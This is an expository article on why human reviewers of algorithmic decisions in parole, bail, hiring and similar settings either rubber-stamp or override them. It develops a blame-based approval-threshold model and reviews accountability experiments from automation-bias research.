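# Accountability incentives and whether human overseers rubber-stamp or resist algorithms

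## Two ways human review of algorithms goes wrong

Human oversight of algorithms means having a person check a computer system's predictions or recommendations before they take effect. Parole boards, courts, welfare offices, hospitals and employers use it for some decisions, and lawmakers in many countries rely on the reviewer to catch the system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that call for such oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot provide it. Reviewers fail in two opposite ways. Some accept whatever the system proposes, and others overrule it when it is right. One explanation for the difference is accountability, meaning which mistakes a reviewer expects to answer for.

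A New York parole board refused to release a man even though COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated him a low risk. He had murdered a 14-year-old acquaintance when he was 17 and earned three college degrees in prison. An appeals court later called the refusal irrational, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Denial of Parole Was Irrational, Supreme Court Reversed (Second Dept)*. Prisoners rarely win such appeals. In *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, Heller, Green and colleagues (2021) put the share of New York denials overturned on appeal at about 11 percent.

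*Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, includes a recruitment case study of a reviewer who accepts an algorithm's output too readily. Software marks every applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red rejections, and that in law the software alone made those decisions.

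### Scores, recommendations and overrides

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do a particular thing, such as commit a crime or miss a court date. Many are simple sums. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) sets out in full the score that Kentucky used from March 2011 for people awaiting trial, which added up points for the answers to twelve yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, the most of any item. A past misdemeanor conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a verified local address each added 2, so a defendant with only those three scored 6. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges saw only the category.

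A recommendation attaches an action to a risk score. In June 2011 Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges set no money bail, the sum a defendant must post to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk. Another legislature could have used the same scores to recommend release for the low-risk group only. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls this step a normative mapping from predictions to actions, and complains that people usually use the word "algorithm" for both the predictions and the mapping.

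Albright sorts the possible systems into four groups, ordered by how much they rely on the algorithm. In the first, the decision-maker gets no algorithmic information. In the second, the system supplies a prediction and leaves the rest to the person. New York parole belongs here. A 2011 amendment, which the court set out in *Matter of Freeman v Evans*, required the board to adopt procedures based on risk and needs principles that would "assist" its members in choosing whom to release. In the third group, which includes Kentucky after June 2011, the person receives a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, an automatic rule determines the outcome. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer whose software classifies drivers as safe or unsafe from their social media posts and sets the premium accordingly.

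People who formally make the final decision can still defer to an algorithm in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, but left officers to decide between custody and rehabilitation. The officers frequently followed the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat it as if it were running by itself.

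Another common set of terms describes the person's role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human in the loop, who approves each decision; a human on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions; and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Parole commissioners, bail judges and the ICO's hiring manager are all in the loop.

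An override is a human decision that departs from the algorithm's recommendation or from what its score implies. The definition is easy to apply when the algorithm makes a recommendation. For example, a Kentucky judge who set money bail for a low-risk defendant in July 2011 overrode the recommendation. When the algorithm gives only a score, someone has to decide what a low score implies. New York's regulations settle this for parole. If the board refuses parole to a person with low COMPAS scores, it must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that person.

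### The errors

A reviewer deciding whether to approve something can make two mistakes. A harmful approval allows a person or action that then does harm, as when a board paroles someone who goes on to commit a robbery. A needless block stops a person or action that would have done no harm. Needless blocks are harder to notice. As McKay points out, a lender can see that a borrower defaulted and a court can see that a defendant failed to appear, but nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or a jailed defendant would have appeared.

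Rubber-stamping means approving an algorithm's recommendations with little or no examination of the case. It need not be lenient, because the recommendation may be to reject. A hiring manager who rubber-stamps the software's rejections will turn away any good candidates it has wrongly marked for rejection. The term describes how the reviewer worked, not whether the decision was right. If the software is accurate, most rubber-stamped decisions will be correct.

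Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, so that its errors go unnoticed or get acted on. Green, following older research on cockpits and control rooms, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. As an example of commission, Green cites an arrest that Detroit police made solely on the basis of a clearly mistaken facial recognition match.

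Automation bias and rubber-stamping overlap but are not the same. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The suggestions influenced these doctors even though they were examining the images. Conversely, a clerk who doesn't trust the software may approve everything it produces because the queue is long.

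Reviewers also differ in what they can do about a bad proposal. At a veto-only gate, the human can allow or block a proposal but cannot change it or propose another. Many of the prompts that ask a person to permit an AI agent's next action work this way. New York's courts have roughly this power over the parole board, since a judge who finds a refusal irrational can order a new interview but cannot grant parole. Some overseers have even less power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its External Advisory Group could not change how the regulator applied it.

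### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that the errors a reviewer is held accountable for predict both how often the reviewer overrides the algorithm and in which direction. If a parole commissioner releases a prisoner who then kills someone, the commissioner's name is on the decision. If the board holds a harmless man for another two years, nothing reveals the mistake. If the claim is right, commissioners will often override low risk scores and rarely override high ones. This pattern, in which nearly all overrides go toward the restrictive option, is called caution-biased override.

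If a reviewer's superiors ask only why the queue is so long, the claim predicts few overrides in either direction, because each override takes time and the reviewer may never face consequences for a wrong approval. Deployment pressure, the push to get a system into use and working at the expected pace, is also a form of accountability, but it makes the reviewer answer for speed instead of harm, so rubber-stamping can happen without anyone ordering it. Employers buy recruitment software to cut human labour, as the ICO notes, and a manager who reads every red application carefully undoes that saving.

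Reviewers can also be blamed for overriding an algorithm. The EDPS warns that operators may decline to overrule a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if its recommendation later proves right. Such a reviewer would defer even with plenty of time.

Four other explanations could produce some of the same behaviour. The one most favourable to reviewers is that they have information the algorithm lacks. A judge sees the police report and the defendant, and the score includes neither. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools in the courts, describes a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose case reports mentioned aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse tended to jail people with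 out-of-state addresses, although the address was a weak predictor of misconduct. So private information explains some good overrides, but the freedom to override also allows bad ones. With such a small sample, the split between the two groups is suggestive at most.

A psychological explanation is that both failures come from how much reviewers trust algorithms. The French data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), describes them as rigid attitudes, either blind acceptance (automation bias or acceptance bias) or rejection on principle (aversion bias). If so, changing who gets blamed should have little effect on how reviewers behave. Distrust alone would also not make overrides lean toward caution, because a judge who thinks a score is worthless should ignore its high ratings as readily as its low ones.

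The effect of time pressure is harder to separate from the effect of incentives, because managers judged on speed are usually also short of time. An employer could test this by halving the queue while still judging managers by throughput. Scrutiny should rise if lack of time was the obstacle, but if the incentive was, managers would still have reason to finish early. A heavy load also doesn't always lead to agreement with the machine, since a refusal can be as quick to write as an approval. New York's commissioners have at times had about 1,000 cases each, against 250 to 300 in many other states, and the board still refused most of the people who came before it.

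The law may also set aims other than risk. New York's parole statute bars release that would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law", and most of the refusals that Heller and colleagues read relied on the original crime. A commissioner who denies parole to a low-risk murderer on that ground has not made a prediction error. This is the most difficult rival to the blame explanation in the parole case, because both predict overrides in the same direction. Citing the crime is also the easiest justification for a commissioner who is actually worried about headlines, so the stated reasons are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

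These explanations can all be true of one person. Evidence for the accountability claim would come from a case where decisions change when blame changes but the score, the law's aims and the reviewer's information do not. Kentucky came close in 2011, when a new law introduced the recommendation and the scoring method stayed the same. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they were already using in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for that change, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent.

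### Telling review from rubber-stamping

Under the policies Green surveyed, rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful oversight, but none of them gives a standard for recognising it. The most readily available measure is the agreement rate, the share of recommendations that the reviewer accepts, but it cannot identify rubber-stamping. If a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who rejects only those 50 has the same 95% agreement rate as one who rejects 50 correct recommendations and accepts every wrong one.

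| Reviewer | Agreement rate | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Finds and overrides the 50 wrong ones | 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 50 at random | 95% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 95 |

The last two reviewers have the same agreement rate, but one of them has nearly doubled the system's errors. In general, if *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *o* the share the reviewer overrides, and *p* the share of those overrides that hit a wrong recommendation, the final error rate is *e* + *o*(1 − 2*p*). Overriding reduces the number of errors only when *p* is above one half, though this threshold changes if one kind of error is worse than the other. A high agreement rate may mean a good system or a lazy reviewer, and a low one doesn't show that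 the reviewer is diligent. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that a system which needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be in use.

Agreement with an algorithm does not show that it influenced a judge, who may have reached the same decision without help. *Man and machine* reports that in the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score used in the United States, followed them 70 percent of the time. Their rates of wrongly predicted and wrongly missed reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without the tool. From this and similar work, the review concludes that judges show no sign of over-reliance. This conclusion may not apply to a hiring dashboard, because in court the judge's name goes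 on each order.

Better evidence starts with the direction of overrides. If a reviewer overrides the score 200 times and 190 of those overrides are toward refusal, neither random error nor general distrust easily explains the pattern. Direction also has to be examined by type of case, because an overall average can hide opposing patterns. *Man and machine* reports that, in Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found judges' departures from a sentencing tool were more lenient for defendants of some ages, marital statuses and employment situations, and harsher for Black defendants.

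The accuracy of overrides matters most but is hard to measure. Crime outcomes exist only for people who were released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. When a judge jails a low-risk defendant, no one can check whether the judge was right. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2018 bail study *Man and machine* describes at length, used the fact that their courts randomly assigned cases to judges of differing strictness. For example, one judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and another 70. Their defendants are alike on average, so if the lenient judge also frees everyone the strict one would, the gap in misconduct between the two groups shows how the extra 20 behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers could only simulate outcomes under a range of assumptions. They also chose a setting where judges were legally required to consider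 only flight and rearrest. Parole overrides are harder to evaluate because one that looks inaccurate as a forecast may be a lawful judgment about punishment.

Time per case is easy to record, and the EDPS checklist includes operators' average reaction time. A very short time on a long file is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Other short times are harder to interpret, because a skilled reviewer decides easy cases quickly. A better sign is whether reviewers take longer on harder cases. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on every application, clear or doubtful, is probably not reading them.

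The most direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the testers know are wrong, as the mammogram experiment did. The EDPS checklist applies this method to ordinary operations. It proposes that organisations regularly insert simulated anomalies where this can harm no one, and record how accurately and how fast operators respond. It also suggests periodically testing operators without the system's help, which gives the baseline that an agreement rate lacks. The right answer to a planted error is on record, so the selective labels problem disappears. But planted errors can change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Reviewers who know that the queue contains tests and that someone will count the misses may start reading the files because they are now accountable for errors that previously had no consequences for them.

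## How blame sets the point at which a reviewer says no

Suppose a parole commissioner must approve or refuse one prisoner's release and considers only how each possible mistake would affect the commissioner personally. Let *p* be the probability that the prisoner will do harm if released. The commissioner's penalty for a harmful approval, *a*, includes the blame, career damage and extra work that follow when a released prisoner commits a crime. The commissioner's penalty for a needless refusal, *b*, includes any personal consequences of holding someone who would have done no harm. Correct decisions carry no penalty.

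Releasing the prisoner has an expected cost of *pa*. Refusing costs *b* only if the prisoner would have been harmless, which has probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*b*. The commissioner therefore approves when

*pa* < (1 − *p*)*b*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*).

The fraction *b*/(*a* + *b*) is the approval threshold, the highest estimated probability of harm at which the reviewer still approves. The same rule applies to any yes-or-no decision in which the two errors are not equally bad. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) derives it for a language model choosing whether to act or hold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* is the usual reference in machine learning.

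### The same prisoner under different kinds of blame

Suppose a harmful release causes society a loss of 4 units and a needless refusal causes a loss of 1. The numbers are illustrative, and the threshold depends only on their ratio. A commissioner who personally bore these losses would refuse release when the risk exceeded 1/(4 + 1), or 0.20. The commissioner would release a prisoner with a 10 percent risk, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 from release and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from refusal. The commissioner would keep a prisoner with a 40 percent risk inside, because the expected loss is 1.6 from release and 0.6 from refusal.

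Now suppose almost nobody notices needless refusals, so *b* falls to 0.05 while *a* stays at 4. The threshold falls to 0.05/4.05, or about 0.012. The commissioner's expected blame for refusing the 10 percent prisoner is now 0.045, compared with 0.4 for releasing him, so the commissioner refuses. If a tool recommends release whenever the risk is below 20 percent, this commissioner overrides it for every prisoner between 1.2 and 20 percent, and never overrides a recommendation to refuse. The overrides are biased towards caution even if the commissioner fully believes the risk scores.

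The opposite happens in an office that punishes delay and seldom traces harm back to the person who approved it. With *a* at 0.4 and *b* at 1, the threshold is 1/1.4, about 0.71. The reviewer approves the 40 percent case because the expected penalty is 0.16 for approving and 0.6 for blocking. This reviewer also overrides the tool's recommendation to block cases between 20 and 71 percent. A high threshold makes a reviewer lenient, but it doesn't explain why someone would approve cases without reading them.

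Managers who punish delay usually can't tell a needless block from a justified one, so they may penalize the reviewer for both. The penalty for blocking is then *b* whatever the risk, and the reviewer approves when *p* < *b*/*a*. This barely changes the parole commissioner's threshold, which rises from 0.0123 to 0.0125. The hurried reviewer's threshold becomes 2.5, and since no probability exceeds 1, that reviewer would approve everything, including cases certain to do harm.

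A lopsided pattern of errors can be justified. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that society may reasonably prefer one kind of error because the two differ in how much harm they do or how hard they are to reduce. The paper also gives less respectable reasons. One error may be more visible to the people judging a risk-averse decision-maker, or approvals may burden the decision-maker while benefiting others. In the parole example, the social threshold of 0.20 already leans toward refusal, so the distortion is the gap between that and the commissioner's 0.012. A commissioner at 0.012 acts as if one crime by a released prisoner were as bad as about 80 needless refusals, and anyone who defends that threshold should be willing to defend that ratio.

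### Why a needless block costs so little

Albright models bail decisions by assuming that the only penalty judges face is damage to their reputations. If a judge sets money bail and the defendant gets out and is arrested again, the harsh choice looks correct and does the judge's reputation no harm. If a judge sets no money bail and the defendant commits a crime, the choice looks like a mistake. If the defendant stays in jail, no one can observe whether he would have committed a crime had he been released.

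*The Selective Labels Problem* examines how missing outcomes hamper researchers, but those missing outcomes also protect judges from blame. Suppose a parole board refuses to release 100 prisoners, each with a 10 percent risk of committing a crime. About 90 of them would have done no harm, but nobody can tell which ones. If the board had released all 100, about ten would have committed crimes, and each crime would have had a victim and a commissioner who signed the release. A statistician could estimate the number of needless refusals, but the estimate would embarrass the board as a whole without implicating any one commissioner.

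Blocked actions leave the same gap. If an AI agent asks to delete a folder of old files and the reviewer blocks it, nobody finds out whether anyone would have missed the files. But a reviewer who blocks a security update may later face a break-in through the hole the update would have closed. In that case the needless block also leads to harm with a known date and victim, and *b* is large. Because the visibility of needless blocks depends on the setting, *b* has to be estimated separately for each kind of decision.

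Refusal can also be attractive when nobody is especially harsh on failure. In the model of *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025), an adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky one, and the job market infers the adviser's ability from what happens. Safe advice produces no evidence, so the adviser's reputation doesn't change. An adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend the risk can expect to lose reputation by doing so, and therefore advisers don't recommend some worthwhile risks. Refusing parole is safe advice in this sense. The effect disappears if an adviser always or never recommends the risk, because the recommendation then carries no information about ability.

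### When it pays to look

So far the reviewer has known *p*, but in practice a reviewer starts with a rough idea of how often cases like this one go wrong and learns more only by reading the file. Let *q* be that base rate of harm, *d* the chance that a close look spots a harmful case, and *e* the effort of looking, in the same units as *a*. For a reviewer who would otherwise approve, looking helps only when it uncovers harm. That happens with probability *qd* and spares the reviewer *a*, so looking is worthwhile only if *qda* > *e*.

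Suppose one case in 100 is harmful, a reviewer who looks closely catches 80 percent of those, and the effort of looking is 0.01. When *a* is 4, the gain from looking is 0.01 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.032, about three times the effort. When *a* is 0.4, the gain is 0.0032, about a third of the effort, so the reviewer approves the case without reading it. The gain equals the effort when *a* is 1.25.

The threshold depends on the ratio of the two penalties, but the reviewer's effort depends on their size. If a reviewer's superiors hardly care about either mistake, *a* might be 0.04 and *b* 0.01. The threshold is then 0.20, which is what society would want, but the gain from looking is only 0.00032. This reviewer has no reason to favor approval or refusal, but also no reason to open the file, so following the score is easiest. Increasing *a* alone would make the reviewer look, but it would also lower the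 threshold, toward refusal. Increasing both penalties in proportion adds scrutiny without bias.

Excessive caution can also remove the reason to read a file. Suppose the commissioner with the 0.012 threshold gets a prisoner with a 10 percent risk. Reading the file would catch 80 percent of dangerous prisoners, and in this case it reveals nothing wrong. The risk falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 0.022, which is still above the threshold. The commissioner would refuse whatever the file contained, so there is no point in reading it. A board that refuses nearly everyone may therefore examine its cases as little as a clerk who approves nearly everything.

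Some skipped checks are sensible. A reviewer who bears the full social cost of 4 stops checking when the harm rate falls below about 0.3 percent, and below that rate the check isn't worth making for society either. At *a* = 0.4, the reviewer stops checking when the harm rate falls below about 3 percent, and so skips worthwhile checks when the rate is between about 0.3 and 3 percent.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, measures the same trade-off in minutes. A worker checks an AI system's draft. Finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking saves time overall only if the draft's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Lijo notes that the later loss often falls on someone else. If the worker bore only 60 of the 600 minutes, the break-even rate would rise to 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent,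 and the worker would pass on drafts unread from a system that was wrong one time in twelve. Lijo also considers a worker who knows the system's error rate and checks the optimal amount. Above the break-even rate, this worker passes on an error in the same share of drafts, about 0.85 percent here, however good the system is. A more accurate system therefore saves the worker time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the system's error rate falls below break-even and checking stops.

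Employers find it harder to pay for attention as the system improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that if pay rises linearly with the accuracy of the final output, the payment needed to keep a risk-neutral worker checking grows at least as fast as 1 divided by the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy can slow that growth, but the payment still rises without limit. In the example, the break-even *a* rises from 1.25 to 12.5 if the harm rate falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Their paper, *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proposes planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward depends on how often the employer plants errors. If one file in 20 held a planted error and the reviewer faced a penalty of 0.4 for missing it, the gain from looking would rise from 0.0032 to about 0.019, enough to justify the effort. This method works only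 if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises studies of overreliance on AI, which offer some evidence that people engage more when checking takes less effort or when the consequences of an error are more salient. Most of the oversight research it draws on predates AI agents that work for hours on their own, so the size of the effect with such agents is unknown.

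When reviewers change their threshold for saying no, they make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, whereas greater effort should reduce both. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examined tennis umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye review, in which ball-tracking cameras can publicly overturn a call. Before the change, umpires got 11.6 percent of serves and 15.6 percent of other shots wrong when the ball landed within 100 mm of a line. Afterwards, they mainly traded one kind of error for the other on serves but made fewer mistakes on other shots. Public correction seems to have shifted the umpires' threshold on serves and improved their accuracy on other shots, so the response to blame may depend on whether trying harder can help.

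### Officials who avoid complaints

Economists studied officials' fear of blame long before risk scores spread. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models an official who decides whether to give a client a benefit. The official's information is imperfect but improves with effort. The client knows whether they deserve the benefit but wants it either way, so they complain if wrongly refused and keep quiet if wrongly approved. The official's superior can investigate any case, though investigations can fail, and penalises the official when one reveals a wrong decision. The superior uses complaints to choose which cases to investigate.

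Suppose the official is 90 percent sure that a claim is undeserved. If the official refuses it, there is a 10 percent chance that the refusal is wrong and the client complains. If the official grants it, nobody will complain, so the superior can discover a mistake only through an audit. Let *s* be the probability that the official's information is right, *R* the rate at which the superior investigates complaints, and *r* the rate at which the superior audits granted claims. The official follows the information and refuses only if (1 − *s*)*R* ≤ *sr*. In Prendergast's example, the cost of investigating rises with the square of its frequency, and a superior who considered only the value of correcting errors would investigate every complaint and audit 10 percent of grants. The official would then be penalized 10 percent of the time for refusing and 9 percent of the time for granting, and so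 would grant the claim.

To prevent this, the superior has to ignore some legitimate complaints and audit more grants than the errors alone would justify. Prendergast concludes that clients then get fewer benefits than they would if the superior could investigate efficiently and still rely on honest refusals. The policy can also slow decisions, because officials who have waited and learned more are less afraid to refuse. An agency that ignores complaints may therefore be guarding against officials who give in too easily. A companion article, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), finds that client feedback helps when clients and superiors want the same thing and can do harm when they don't.

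Prendergast's official errs toward approval and the parole commissioner toward refusal because each avoids the mistake that a complainant can prove. An applicant wrongly refused benefits has evidence, and an investigation can establish whether he was eligible. A refused prisoner can complain too, but every prisoner would claim to be harmless, and no investigation can establish what he would have done if released. The informative complaints in parole come from victims of released prisoners.

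*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) centres on threats to embarrass officials. In its model, a regulator sets terms for a company, and these should be generous if the company's costs are high and tough if they are low. Only the company knows its costs for certain, and it never prefers a tough decision. Regulators differ in how well they read the evidence, and each knows their own ability. They want to make good decisions, but they also care what their peers and future employers think of them. The company commits in advance to publicising some of the regulator's mistakes and keeping quiet about others.

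If regulators care little about their reputation, they all follow their evidence. Once they care enough, the company publicises only tough mistakes. Able regulators still follow their evidence, because scrutiny reveals their skill. Less able regulators are sometimes generous when their evidence favours a tough decision, because generous mistakes stay hidden. They can't do this every time, because then peers would take any tough decision as proof of ability, and even less able regulators would gain by being tough.

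If the company publicised generous mistakes instead, regulators would be biased toward toughness, which is close to the position of parole boards. Leaver's regulators make unbiased decisions when the company publicises both kinds of mistake or neither. The model also implies that bias is concentrated among less able regulators, whereas the simple threshold formula applies to everyone with the same costs.

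Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, using the length of commissioners' terms as a sign of how much they worry about their next job. Commissions with longer terms reviewed electricity rates more often, especially when companies' costs were falling and a review could cut prices. When operating costs were lowest, a review was about 12 percentage points more likely under six-year terms than under five-year terms, but there was no difference when costs were highest. Each extra year of term was associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. Under the rival theory, that long terms give companies time to bribe regulators, there should be fewer reviews, the opposite of what Leaver found. But term length is only an indirect measure of concern for reputation, and Leaver did not observe the companies' threats.

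### What the model leaves out

The commissioner in the formula cares only about blame. Real commissioners probably also mind keeping a harmless man in prison, even if nobody finds out. Suppose the commissioner feels half of each social cost on top of the blame. Then *a* becomes 4 + 2 = 6 and *b* becomes 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the threshold rises from 0.012 to 0.084, which is closer to the socially best threshold but still below it. Leaver's model includes this kind of concern for social costs, but Prendergast's doesn't.

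Professional norms can affect decisions in ways that a cost does not capture. A judge may read every file because reading them is part of the job, even when *qda* is far below *e*. A commissioner may refuse a low-risk prisoner because the law allows refusal based on the original crime, and the threshold then depends on something other than risk.

The effects of misjudged probabilities are harder to separate from those of blame. A commissioner with a threshold of 0.20 who judges a 5 percent risk to be 25 percent will refuse, and so will one who judges it correctly but has a threshold below 0.05. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Albright suggests that the news made the consequences of lenient mistakes worse, but it could also have made every defendant seem more dangerous. One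 way to tell the difference is to ask people for a probability before they know what decision it will be used for. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* does this with language models, collecting each model's estimate before presenting any actions or payoffs.

In Lijo's model, trusting a system too much loses more time than trusting it too little. A worker who believes a system errs a tenth as often as it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once the missed errors are counted, provided the system errs often enough to need checking. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of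 briefs, up from none. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, who would also have their own impressions of the system.

The biggest risk with the formula is that it can fit any threshold, because some ratio of costs will produce it. An analyst who infers *a* and *b* from a reviewer's decisions will therefore always find values that work. Testing the model requires measuring or changing the costs separately from the decisions. It would count against the model if reviewers kept the same threshold after an employer made needless blocks as visible and embarrassing as harmful approvals, or if their scrutiny stayed the same when the penalty for harm rose tenfold. It would also count against the model if reviewers who answer only for harm overrode toward release as often as toward refusal. A null result would mean less if the reviewers didn't believe the new penalties would be enforced.

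The predictions below leave out the protection a reviewer may get from having followed a recommendation, and they assume that reviewers estimate risk correctly. The column on looking uses the earlier values of 0.01 for the base rate, 0.8 for the chance of spotting harm and 0.01 for effort.

| Mistakes the reviewer answers for | *a* | *b* | Approval threshold | Gain from looking | Predicted behaviour |
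|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at their social cost | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.032, so looks | Overrides in either direction when the file contradicts the score |
| Harm, and almost never needless blocks | 4 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.032, so looks | Overrides toward refusal; above the threshold, may refuse without reading |
| Delay, and seldom harm | 0.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.0032, so doesn't look | Approves nearly everything unread |
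| Neither, to any great extent | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.00032, so doesn't look | Follows the score unread, whether it implies approval or refusal |

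## Experiments that make people answerable for their decisions

In the blame model, the size of a reviewer's penalties determines whether it is worth reading the file, and the ratio between them sets the approval threshold. Accountability could therefore make people check more, change the point at which they say no, or both. Experimenters test this by telling some participants that they will have to justify their decisions to someone, while the others see the same information and decide privately. Differences in private knowledge or legal aims complicate the evidence from courts and parole boards, but they can't explain a difference between these groups. Few experiments have measured both effects at once.

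### Whether accountable people check more

Much of the early evidence comes from Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who studied automated cockpits for NASA in the 1990s. One of their tasks shows how often people missed a machine's errors when nobody held them to account. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 undergraduates steer a symbol with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The students with the aid still did better overall,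 responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two simulated flight studies, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern among people who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance. These comparisons rely on how accountable people said they felt, so they can't show that accountability caused the checking, since a conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments.

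Imposing accountability on professionals had less effect. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens, in scenarios where they could make both kinds of automation error. Imposed accountability did not significantly change the pilots' performance, but in an analysis added afterwards, pilots who reported an internal sense of accountability did better. Imposed accountability may have had little effect because airline pilots already answer to employers and regulators. If so, the null result is poor evidence about a hiring manager who answers to nobody for rejected applicants.

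Imposed accountability seems to have worked better with students. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites that experiment and one by Shah and Bliss as evidence that accountability can improve performance.

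Shah and Bliss, in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid. The aid was right 60 percent of the time for some students and 80 percent for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among accountable students. This would make sense if accountable students relied on their own judgment, because the aid's reliability would then matter less. But with so few students, the study could easily have missed a real difference among the accountable ones.

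In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested a much weaker form of accountability. Participants chose job applicants using a dashboard with recommendations from an AI system. One group received general information about the system, another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. Participants who checked the recommendations more intensively chose more suitable applicants. The warning about errors increased checking, but to the researchers' surprise, the reminder of responsibility did not.

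One explanation, based on the model, is that a warning about errors raises participants' estimate of *q*, the base rate of harm, and so the gain from checking, *qda*. Telling them that they are responsible raises the penalty *a* only if they expect someone to hold them responsible, and the instruction gave them no particular reason to expect that.

### Whether accountable people say no sooner

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the US market. The experiment varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether participants had to account for their judgments. Participants were more willing to accept drugs with greater benefits and smaller risks. They were especially unwilling to accept risk if the drug was not yet on the market and they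 felt accountable.

When a drug not yet on the market posed a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed. They thought about the problem in more complex ways, but this did not remove the bias. Tetlock and Boettger attribute the bias to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, combined with a wish to avoid blame.

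The drug experiment also suggests that accountability may push people toward keeping things as they are. Approving a new drug can harm people who would otherwise have been safe, just as releasing a prisoner can. Participants were more willing to accept risk when the drug was already on sale and keeping it there changed nothing. A reviewer deciding whether to shut down a running service might likewise lean toward leaving it on, even if it is risky. Both explanations predict that parole will be refused, because the prisoner is already in prison.

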